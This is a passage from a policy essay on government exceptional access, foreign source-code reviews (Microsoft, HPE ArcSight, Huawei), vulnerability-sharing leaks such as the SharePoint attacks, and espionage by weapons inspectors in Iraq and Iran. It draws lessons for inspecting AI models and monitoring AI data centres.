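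The paper puts the burden of proof on governments by listing questions that any concrete proposal for exceptional access should answer, though it doesn't prove that safe access is impossible. The Juniper case adds the question of whether an intruder could replace the authorised key, as happened there. Most of the debate had been about thieves stealing it. A government that negotiates a private login for testing a foreign AI model would face the same risk, because an intruder might replace the inspector's credentials with his own without altering the model.

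The strongest reply came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in a 2018 essay for Lawfare. They proposed a method that needs no master key. In most encrypted messaging services, the provider's servers tell each phone which devices belong to a conversation. When it received a legal order, the provider would add the police to a suspect's chat as an extra participant and suppress the notice that someone had joined. The messages would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the police would receive them too. Levy and Robinson compared this to clipping a wire onto a phone line, and they accepted that investigators could not expect to succeed every time. They also thought that the details of any such scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch services, as Martin (2026) notes in *UK court confirms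 British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

This deals well with the stolen-key problem, because the provider has to act separately for each suspect and there is no store of keys to steal. It also relies on a power providers already have, since a dishonest one could add a hidden participant today. However, the provider would have to build and maintain software that hides participants from users, and an intruder on its servers could use that software too. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp signed an open letter against the idea in 2019. The proposal also leaves open the question of other governments, because a provider that has built the feature for Britain can no longer tell India or China that it doesn't exist.

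### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's next major attempt concerned stored data, which police can't get by joining a conversation. By default, Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos and can decrypt them when it receives a lawful order. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), keeps most of the keys on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data they protect.

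In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Home Office wanted to be able to access encrypted data stored by Apple users anywhere in the world, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK tribunal to hold 2026 hearing on challenges to secret order*. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain the same month. Martin suggests that this withdrawal in effect complied with the order. That may be right for British customers, but withdrawing the feature in Britain would not have satisfied an order that also covered users elsewhere.

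The American government objected strongly. Donald Trump compared the order to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Britain issued a new order the following month. The Financial Times reported it in October and quoted two senior British government figures as saying that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new order covers only users in Britain.

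Apple's first legal challenge ended when circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. The government still refused to say whether any notice existed. It let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress, according to a letter from two members of Congress quoted in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November the three judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice, though its contents remain secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges inferred the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, so official confirmation would tell hostile actors little new.

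A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That fairly describes the default setting, under which Apple has always held the keys. But Apple designed ADP so that it would not hold the keys, and maintaining that ability for ADP would mean taking them back. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will.

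The Apple case is an imperfect test of whether one government's demand for access leads others to make the same demand. Apple has not built special access for Britain, so other governments cannot cite such access as a precedent, and any similar demands they have made may be secret, as Britain's was. They can still cite how the dispute has gone so far. Apple has shown that it can withdraw ADP in a single country, and the Trump administration eased its pressure once Britain reportedly limited the order to British users. Another government could now make the same limited demand and expect less trouble from Washington. An AI developer could also respond to a demand for access by leaving the market. That would probably protect its secrets better than withdrawing ADP protected Apple's British customers, because a withheld model stays closed, while iCloud data without ADP is open to lawful orders.

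As of 21 November 2026, new customers in Britain could not turn on ADP. Existing users would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline. The tribunal had not decided whether the notice was lawful, including whether the Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers. The parties were aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

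## Source code reviews and early warnings of software flaws

A government that runs foreign software may reasonably fear a hidden weakness like the one in Dual EC. It can look for one by reading the source code, the instructions programmers write, which a computer translates into the finished program. Software companies usually keep this code secret because competitors could copy it and hackers could search it for mistakes.

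### Microsoft opens Windows

In January 2003 Microsoft began letting governments read the Windows source code through its free Government Security Program. The first participants Microsoft (2003) announced were NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for the state agency in charge of government communications. Participants could examine the code with a review tool, visit the company's headquarters and talk to its engineers. Microsoft had a commercial reason to offer this access. Atlas's director said that the lack of source code had limited the Russian authorities' desire to use Microsoft products.

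China joined the next month through the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), which tests and certifies security products. Reviewers would log in with a smart card and read the code online. Microsoft (2003) said a signatory could authorise agencies it sponsored to do security research under the agreement. In September CNITSEC opened a review laboratory in Beijing. Seven more organisations, including the security company Topsec, signed up to use it, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003).

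By September 2004 the programme had about 30 signatories, including both China and Taiwan, and Microsoft had added the code of its Office software, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) reported. In 2016 almost 70 agencies from almost 40 governments and international organisations were taking part. No public evidence shows that any government joined because a rival had. Microsoft was already in talks with more than 20 countries at the launch and offered them all much the same thing. The spread inside China is easier to trace, since access went from one signatory to eight organisations in seven months.

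Some of those organisations were close to Chinese intelligence. In *Adam Kozy Testimony* (2022), Kozy told a US congressional commission that CNITSEC is the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A 2009 US diplomatic cable raised similar concerns about Topsec, which had employed a well-known Chinese hacker until March 2003, six months before it gained access to the Windows code. The cable described a "strong possibility" that China was using talent from private companies for hacking. The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010) suggested that China may have used the source code to develop attacks, but it described no attack traced to the code. Microsoft replied that participants read the code in a managed and audited environment.

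Microsoft nevertheless opened a new review site in Beijing in 2016. According to Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced*, visitors could study its products by hand or with software tools but could not alter what customers received. The company said in 2025 that it had long since retired its Chinese sites and that nobody had visited one since 2019.

### Russia's review of ArcSight

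Microsoft had offered its code to win customers. Russia later made code reviews a condition for selling some products to its public sector. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American technology company, underwent such a review in 2016 for its ArcSight program. ArcSight collects activity records from across a network and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as a burst of failed logins. The US Army, Navy and Air Force used it, and it helped guard a Pentagon network that carries classified information.

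*HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), a Reuters investigation published by Fortune, reported that Echelon, a Russian testing company with close ties to the military, reviewed the source code on behalf of FSTEC, a defence agency that counters cyber espionage. Echelon was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB, Russia's security service. HPE said the reviewers worked under close supervision at one of its own research centres outside Russia, and that no code could leave the premises.

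Critics thought these limits did not address the main danger, because a reviewer who spots a flaw can remember it without copying anything. Echelon's directors had written in 2014 that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the foreign and Russian software it reviewed. Allen Pomeroy, a former ArcSight employee, told Reuters that an attacker who exploited a flaw in the program could stop it from detecting an intrusion into the military's network.

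Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, confirmed that he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government. He said he did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission, and FSTEC gave a similar account. A developer who is told first can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. But this safeguard works only if Echelon tells the developer about everything it finds, which no outsider can check.

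The case shows a risk, but nobody Reuters spoke to knew of any hack that the review had made possible. Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that an attacker would still have to get past firewalls and other defences.

The Pentagon agency that runs the military's networks said HPE had not told it about the review, and its contracts did not specifically require companies to disclose such reviews. The agency had not asked to see the source code before buying ArcSight, so Russia had insisted on a closer look at the program than the American military had. *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me* (Rosenzweig, 2017) called Russia's stated purpose of making sure that American intelligence had not hidden spying tools in the software at least nominally reasonable.

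Other companies faced the same choice. Cisco and the German software company SAP accepted Russian reviews. In early 2016, the security software company Symantec began refusing all reviews that governments required for market entry, and its competitor McAfee later made a similar decision, according to Fortune (2017).

Congress responded with Section 1655 of the defence act for 2019, which bars the Pentagon from using certain technology unless the supplier discloses foreign reviews of its code. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, a proposed rule, would require suppliers to answer two questions about the period since 12 August 2013. The first is whether they have let any foreign government review the code of a non-commercial product developed for the department, or agreed to. The second concerns reviews by governments on a list, required by the same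 act, of countries that pose a cyber risk. The second question matters more for a case like ArcSight, which was an off-the-shelf product.

The law lets companies keep selling to Russia and accepting its reviews, as long as they tell the Pentagon. But the Pentagon took more than six years to propose the rule that would write this disclosure requirement into contracts (Crowell & Moring, *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule Requiring Disclosure*, 2024).

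### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain had the opposite problem from HPE's. Its telephone carriers had bought equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the equipment. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei also paid for it, but Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes its staff as security experts independent of the company. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the Oversight Board, which supervised the work, and the accountants Ernst & Young found no major concern about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

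The inspectors did find problems. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the centre had done its technical work properly but that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to its critical networks. A year later the board reported further serious faults in how Huawei developed software. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance", according to Converge Digest, and the board still had no confidence that Huawei could complete its repair programme. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* reported that the board nevertheless considered the risks manageable.

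These findings made it hard to tell whether Britain could trust Huawei. A long list of flaws shows that the inspectors are competent and that the code is poor enough to give openings to any hacker, Chinese or otherwise. The list is little evidence of whether the supplier would help its government in a crisis. A deliberate back door can also look like an ordinary mistake. For example, the misplaced counter in Juniper's firewalls looks the same whether a programmer put it there by accident or on purpose. Even a clean review would have covered only the code the inspectors saw. Someone would still have to check that the program running in a carrier's network came from that code, and then check every update.

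The inspectors also depended on Huawei to fix what they found. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reported that a later review found considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software over three years. By then Britain had already decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks for a different reason. American sanctions had disrupted the company's supply of chips, and in July 2020 the government told carriers to remove Huawei's equipment by the end of 2027.

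Huawei's other customers could have made the same objection that Americans made to Echelon, because the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which would have an obvious use for unpublished flaws in equipment that foreign carriers rely on. The Banbury arrangement was more transparent than the Russian one, since the board published annual reports, but a foreign carrier could not confirm that GCHQ's hackers never learned of the flaws.

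### Early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Companies also share information about known flaws with outsiders. When Microsoft releases a patch to fix a flaw, hackers can compare it with the old version to see what changed, then attack customers who have not installed it. By 2008 attack code sometimes appeared within hours of a patch. Microsoft (2008) therefore announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives makers of security software advance details of flaws so that their defences are ready on the day of the patch. New members got the details 24 hours ahead. Others could get them two weeks ahead, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, quoted in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

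At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and Microsoft had previously suspected some members of leaks. In 2012 it accused Hangzhou DPtech of breaking its non-disclosure agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected that at least two other Chinese members had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign.

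The suspicion returned in July 2025, when hackers attacked customers who ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, on their own servers. The attacks breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, and Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers. A Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, had first demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft told MAPP members about it three times between 24 June and 7 July, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). The attacks began on 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft released its patch the next day but had to issue a stronger one after the hackers got around it.

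The timing is the best evidence of a leak. Hackers who struck on 7 July could not have learned about the flaw from a patch that came out on 8 July, and Childs believes that someone leaked the MAPP information. Other explanations are possible, since several people had known about the flaw since May and the hackers might have found it themselves. A Microsoft spokesman, David Cuddy, said there were "multiple working theories on the cause" and did not say what the company's investigation had found. FDD, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, argues that Microsoft's later restrictions appear to confirm the leak. That goes too far, because a company may close a risky channel without knowing whether anyone has misused it.

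Microsoft imposed the restrictions in July, and they became public in August. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story, explains that the restrictions apply to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. They get a more general written description, and only when the patch comes out.

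### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and may not publish proof-of-concept code at all. The reporting duty seems to extend to flaws that a company finds in other people's products. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

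The rule may not cover a flaw that Microsoft describes to a partner in confidence. If it does, a Chinese member that received the first SharePoint notice on 24 June would have had to report the flaw by 26 June, 11 days before the attacks began. For members that got only 24 hours' notice, the deadline would have fallen after the patch.

The rule requires the ministry to pass the flaw reports it receives to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's emergency response centre for computer security. The centre runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau and Topsec, one of the companies that gained access to the Windows code in 2003. Cary and Del Rosso describe Topsec as a known contractor of the Chinese military. The reports can therefore reach organisations that also support hacking operations, even though the ministry's stated purpose is defensive.

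Evidence that China uses reported flaws for hacking predates the rule. The security company Recorded Future examined 300 flaws in a separate database that the Ministry of State Security runs. The company's report *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing some serious flaws while it assessed their usefulness. In one case, a Chinese hacking group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Office during the delay. The database's operators later changed the original publication dates, which Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* treats as an attempt to hide the practice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) stated outright that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese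 government.

There is less evidence about the 2021 rule itself. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and called this a likely result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They found another sign in CNCERT/CC's public database, which had listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but listed ten in 2022. The drop suggests that the ministry wasn't telling manufacturers about flaws, because if it were, they would release patches and CNCERT/CC could publish the details. A foreign company that complied with the rule also told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products. However, researchers might have reported fewer flaws, and one company's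 experience is weak evidence.

The rule may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch is ready. Cary and Del Rosso think this would give China a considerable advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm who has access because only Chinese nationals can log in. Chinese intelligence also gets flaws from other sources. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that 151 companies that partner with the Ministry of State Security's own database provide it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The 48-hour rule probably adds to that supply, but when Chinese hackers use an unknown flaw, outsiders can rarely tell which source it came from.

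### Reading code and receiving a flaw

To mount an attack, a reviewer in HPE's research centre had to find a flaw in a large program and remember it well enough to write the attack later. The attack also had to work against a network the reviewer had never seen, and it had to do so before HPE found and fixed the flaw. A MAPP member that received proof-of-concept code could skip most of these steps. Microsoft had already found or confirmed the flaw, the code showed how to exploit it, and nearly every customer was vulnerable until the patch came out.

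A supervised room protects well against copying, the main concern when the secret is a large file, but much less well against someone who leaves with a single useful fact. The controlled rooms that some researchers propose for AI testing have the same limit. They can keep a model's weights from leaving, but a tester who uses the model to find flaws in real software has something close to a MAPP notice, and if nobody else knows about those flaws, no patch is on the way.

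Controlling when early warnings of software flaws are shared may offer more protection than a locked room. Cary and Del Rosso compare software flaws to raspberries because both "go bad fast", and they cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing an average of nine days from report to patch in 2018–19. By delaying its notices until the patch is out, Microsoft removed most of their value to hackers, but also to honest Chinese security companies, whose customers run Windows too and now have to wait for their defences.

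## Weapons inspectors and espionage: Iraq and Iran

A software company can refuse a foreign review by giving up the sale, but Iraq had much less choice about inspections in 1991. After a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dismantle the nuclear programme. In January 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence for itself.

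### An inspectorate on loan

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, expected a short technical job in which Iraq would hand over its weapons and the UN would lift an embargo that was costing the country about $30 million a day in oil sales. As he recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), the first warning came in May 1991, when inspectors found the ashes of freshly burned documents outside the laboratories of a chemical weapons plant. The next month, Iraqi troops kept a team out of a military base. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased the trucks and photographed a load of calutrons, huge magnets used to enrich uranium, while Iraqis fired over their heads, according to Frontline's documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

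UNSCOM was poorly equipped to search for what Iraq was hiding. The Security Council had not wanted a permanent bureaucracy, so governments lent much of the staff, as Ekeus explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000). Governments also lent the equipment. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane and paid for its flights. UNSCOM chose what to photograph, and American analysts studied the film in Washington and sent back prints and written reports. In Bahrain, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway, which briefed inspection teams on their way into Iraq and debriefed them afterwards.

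Much of this detail comes from Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer whom UNSCOM hired in 1991 to organise the material. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), he said that the important posts on inspection teams went mostly to Americans and Britons because their governments had the best specialists and were willing to lend them. An agency checking advanced AI would probably have the same difficulty, since few countries have people who can do the work. Ritter's own position was ambiguous, because from July 1995 the US Defense Department paid his salary, and every six months UNSCOM had to ask Washington to extend his contract.

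Inspectors signed an agreement to report only to UNSCOM. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, who might release an inspection report with the most sensitive details removed, such as the names of foreign suppliers. Ekeus believed that most inspectors kept to the agreement, but Ritter said that every government debriefed the people it lent, and that information from Russian inspectors reached Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam Hussein's senior ministers. Ritter acknowledged the double standard, saying "you didn't mind it when the government's on your side."

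### From scanners to black boxes

By the mid-1990s Iraq was using trucks to hide some of what weapons inspectors were looking for. Iraqi minders followed the inspectors and radioed ahead their direction so the trucks could move away. The security units that ran this concealment also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone monitoring those frequencies to find hidden weapons would therefore also hear about Saddam's security.

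In 1995 Ritter suggested that Israel supply inspectors with commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved the idea the following year, according to the Washington Post investigation *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and worked out which units used which frequencies. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. Some contained warnings that inspectors were coming, or orders to hide material. UNSCOM could not read them in time to act, but they showed how the concealment worked.

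Ekeus knew the risk and told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons in this way might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. He later told the Yale-UN Oral History that he had deliberately made the listening a multinational effort without an American lead.

That arrangement ended in March 1998, under his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with fixed, automatic receivers known as black boxes. These monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA and sent the signals through a neighbouring country to the agency's headquarters. American officials said the change was meant to protect inspectors, whose lives would be in danger if Iraqis caught them with scanners. Ritter said that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the results.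 Both explanations could be true. Vest and Madsen (1999) concluded that the main American body behind the eavesdropping was most likely the Special Collection Service, a secret unit run jointly by the CIA and the NSA.

The black boxes still collected information for UNSCOM, but now the NSA chose the frequencies and read the results first. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, whereas the NSA sent partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see them. The United States withheld material it considered irrelevant to UNSCOM's work, including some that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. Officials said that this material had been of little value and that they had passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM could not check these claims, and some of its officials grew so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to inspect raw intercepts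 at the NSA.

The official story changed quickly after newspapers began reporting on this in January 1999. Butler said, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). Clinton administration officials first called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). The next day the Post reported that officials had confirmed the monitoring and admitted keeping some of the results.

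### The hidden antennas

UNSCOM's leaders had approved the scanners and knew about the black boxes. They apparently did not know about another American operation, which used UNSCOM's video cameras.

UNSCOM used cameras to monitor Iraqi weapons plants, but someone had to drive to each plant to change the tapes and batteries. UNSCOM wanted to watch the footage live in Baghdad, so the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays to transmit it. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post told Frontline that the technicians were covert operatives who hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave communications. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, which summarised the Post's March 1999 story, reported that the antennas could intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured forces. Gellman said that most of what the Americans learned was unrelated to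 banned weapons.

The Post relied on documents and unnamed government employees for its claim that UNSCOM had neither known of this operation nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Ekeus said that such an operation, if it took place, was "stupid beyond belief".

Two Americans at UNSCOM may have had reason to suspect spying that its chairman, Ekeus, did not know about. In an interview published as Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said he had once found what looked like American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's cover, and he doubted that Ekeus had approved it. He took his concerns to Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into it or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a written memo but never told Ekeus. "But I'm American, above all else," he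 explained. He would not say whether this was the operation Gellman had described, and he acknowledged that he might have been mistaken.

Ritter's other charges are weaker. He said that nine CIA covert operatives were on a team inspecting Special Republican Guard sites in June 1996, when the United States was backing a coup that relied on units of that force. Ekeus knew that CIA staff worked on inspections, but Ritter conceded that he had no direct evidence of a link to the coup. He also believed that American planners had used his team's findings to choose bombing targets in December 1998, because one target was a barracks that he thought only his inspectors had discovered. Butler strongly doubted this because the Pentagon had many other sources. Leavy denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to try to bring down the Iraqi government. By then Ritter had resigned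 in anger and the FBI had investigated his dealings with Israel, so he had reasons to think badly of Washington.

### How the inspections ended

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying long before newspaper disclosures in 1999 gave the charge a basis in fact. In late 1997 it expelled the American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2. The disclosures did not end the inspections, because UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, around the time of a four-day American and British bombing campaign. The bombing followed Butler's report that Iraq was still obstructing his teams.

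The disclosures made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today wrote that they might have fatally undermined its credibility, and Ekeus thought they had given Russia and others a way to attack it. Some former inspectors put the main blame elsewhere. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, blamed Iraq's behaviour. Ritter pointed to a 1997 speech in which the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, indicated that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed. The speech surely mattered, because Iraq had been promised an end to the oil embargo in return for disarming.

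Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff worked for the UN. These staff came under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Ekeus objected that UNSCOM's inspectors had signed the same obligations as other UN field staff. But signing them doesn't change the fact that an officer on loan from a government returns to a ministry that controls his next promotion.

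UNMOVIC began inspecting in November 2002 and visited 127 sites in six weeks, usually with prompt access. Iraqi officials still complained of a spy operation. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, rejected this in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (Blix, 2003). He had asked Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its banned weapons, and said he wanted to check that they now had peaceful jobs. This explanation is believable, but such a list would also be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, whoever employed the inspectors.

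### Could the inspectors have managed alone?

The case for accepting intelligence from national governments rests on what UNSCOM achieved. In September 1991 Kay's team found plans for a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad office building, then spent four days trapped in the car park because it refused to hand over its photographs of them. UNSCOM set out to account for all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. In 1995 its divers pulled dozens of missile gyroscopes out of the Tigris, and in 1996 it blew up Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ-warfare plant. Ekeus thought in 2000 that no large quantities of weapons remained, and the Americans confirmed this when they searched the country after invading it in 2003.

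Kay said he doubted that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other outside information. The discovery of the gyroscopes supports his view, because the tip came from Israel. The evidence from Al Hakam is more mixed. Frontline credits Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, with exposing the plant after he defected in August 1995. Ekeus said that UNSCOM had already reported the biological programme to the Security Council by then, and that its scientists found traces of anthrax by retesting samples from 1991 with newer DNA methods. In 1997 the biologist Diane Seaman made an important discovery mainly because she skipped tea with the director of a food laboratory and went straight up the back stairs. She met two men hurrying down with briefcases that contained papers on biological work by Saddam Hussein's security service.

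Inspectors needed much less outside help at factories that Iraq had declared. They knew the machines and the staff, checked the production records, and had few confrontations. The claim that inspectors cannot work without national intelligence is therefore too broad, but it holds fairly well when a host is hiding and moving things.

Even then, by Ekeus's estimate, about 90% of suspicious activity proved innocent when his teams looked more closely. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council what he said was evidence that Iraq had cleaned up sites before inspections, and Blix replied that it could have another explanation. Inspectors need enough expertise of their own to doubt what governments give them. Neither Ekeus nor Ritter credits the radio intercepts with any of the finds described here, although the eavesdropping did UNSCOM the most political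 harm.

### Iran and the IAEA

Iranian officials have long accused the IAEA of passing inspectors' findings to Israel and the United States, including the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The agency denies it. Iran has not produced proof that outsiders can check, and no known admissions support its charge as American admissions supported Iraq's. Iraq also lacked proof for years, so Iran could still turn out to be right.

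Iran's adversaries can learn a good deal from the IAEA without spying, because the agency reports its findings to a board of governors that includes the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Ritter recalled that UNSCOM distrusted this openness in the 1990s because it could instead help the country under inspection. UNSCOM staff feared that an Egyptian official at the agency would tell his ambassador what he heard, and that the information would then reach Baghdad.

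In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards. It has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi argued that a memorandum between Washington and Tehran required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

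By November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In early December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), an Iranian state media report.

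Iran's recent public arguments have been mostly about the war. Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that Iran called routine inspections while under attack "materially impracticable". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim. Iran has also cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. The offer gives Iran reasonable grounds to worry that an inspector might take money, though it doesn't show that any has.

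A harder problem would remain even if every inspector were honest. An accurate report on which equipment survived the bombing, or where the enriched uranium is now, would help an attacker plan the next strike even if only the board received it. Grossi replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. The Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", and after 18 months without access the agency cannot verify what happened to nuclear material it once tracked. Both sides have a point, and stricter rules against leaks would not settle the dispute.

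### The one-way rule

UNSCOM's early years suggest that inspectors can accept national intelligence without losing everyone's trust. When Kay briefed the Security Council after the car park standoff in 1991, the first two countries to speak in support were Cuba and Yemen, neither of them friendly to Washington. UNSCOM lost much of its remaining support after the United States took control of the listening operation and kept some of the results. Iran distrusts the IAEA even though there is no public proof of misuse. If the IAEA had refused all outside intelligence, Iran's nuclear sites would still have been just as attractive as targets.

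A one-way rule, under which inspectors may receive information from governments but give none back, is meant to keep the benefits of intelligence while limiting the harm. A government could suggest a site to visit, for example, but would learn the result only when the inspectors reported to everyone. UNSCOM did not follow this rule. Ekeus shared edited reports with governments, partly so that their analysts could give better advice.

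The rule is hard to enforce because asking for help reveals information. When UNSCOM sent the Americans a list of 20 places to photograph, it told them which sites it suspected. A government that supplies a tip can also use satellites to see whether inspectors follow it up. Governments may also expect something in return for their help. Israel helped interpret the U-2 film and, in doing so, saw American photographs of Iraq.

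People and equipment are harder still to control. Inspectors remember what they saw when they go home, and a private conversation with a former colleague leaves no record. A hidden antenna breaks the rule without any inspector knowing. UNSCOM had already used shop-bought scanners in 1996, and it might have prevented hidden antennas by buying its own relays and having its own engineers install them. That would have been slower, and perhaps beyond its abilities. A body monitoring AI data centres would face the same choice if only one of the rival states could build the monitoring devices.

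Some arms treaties limit what inspectors can see, which leaves them with less to pass on. UNSCOM could not easily have worked under such limits, because it did not know what Iraq was hiding or where.

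## Treaty inspections designed to protect secrets

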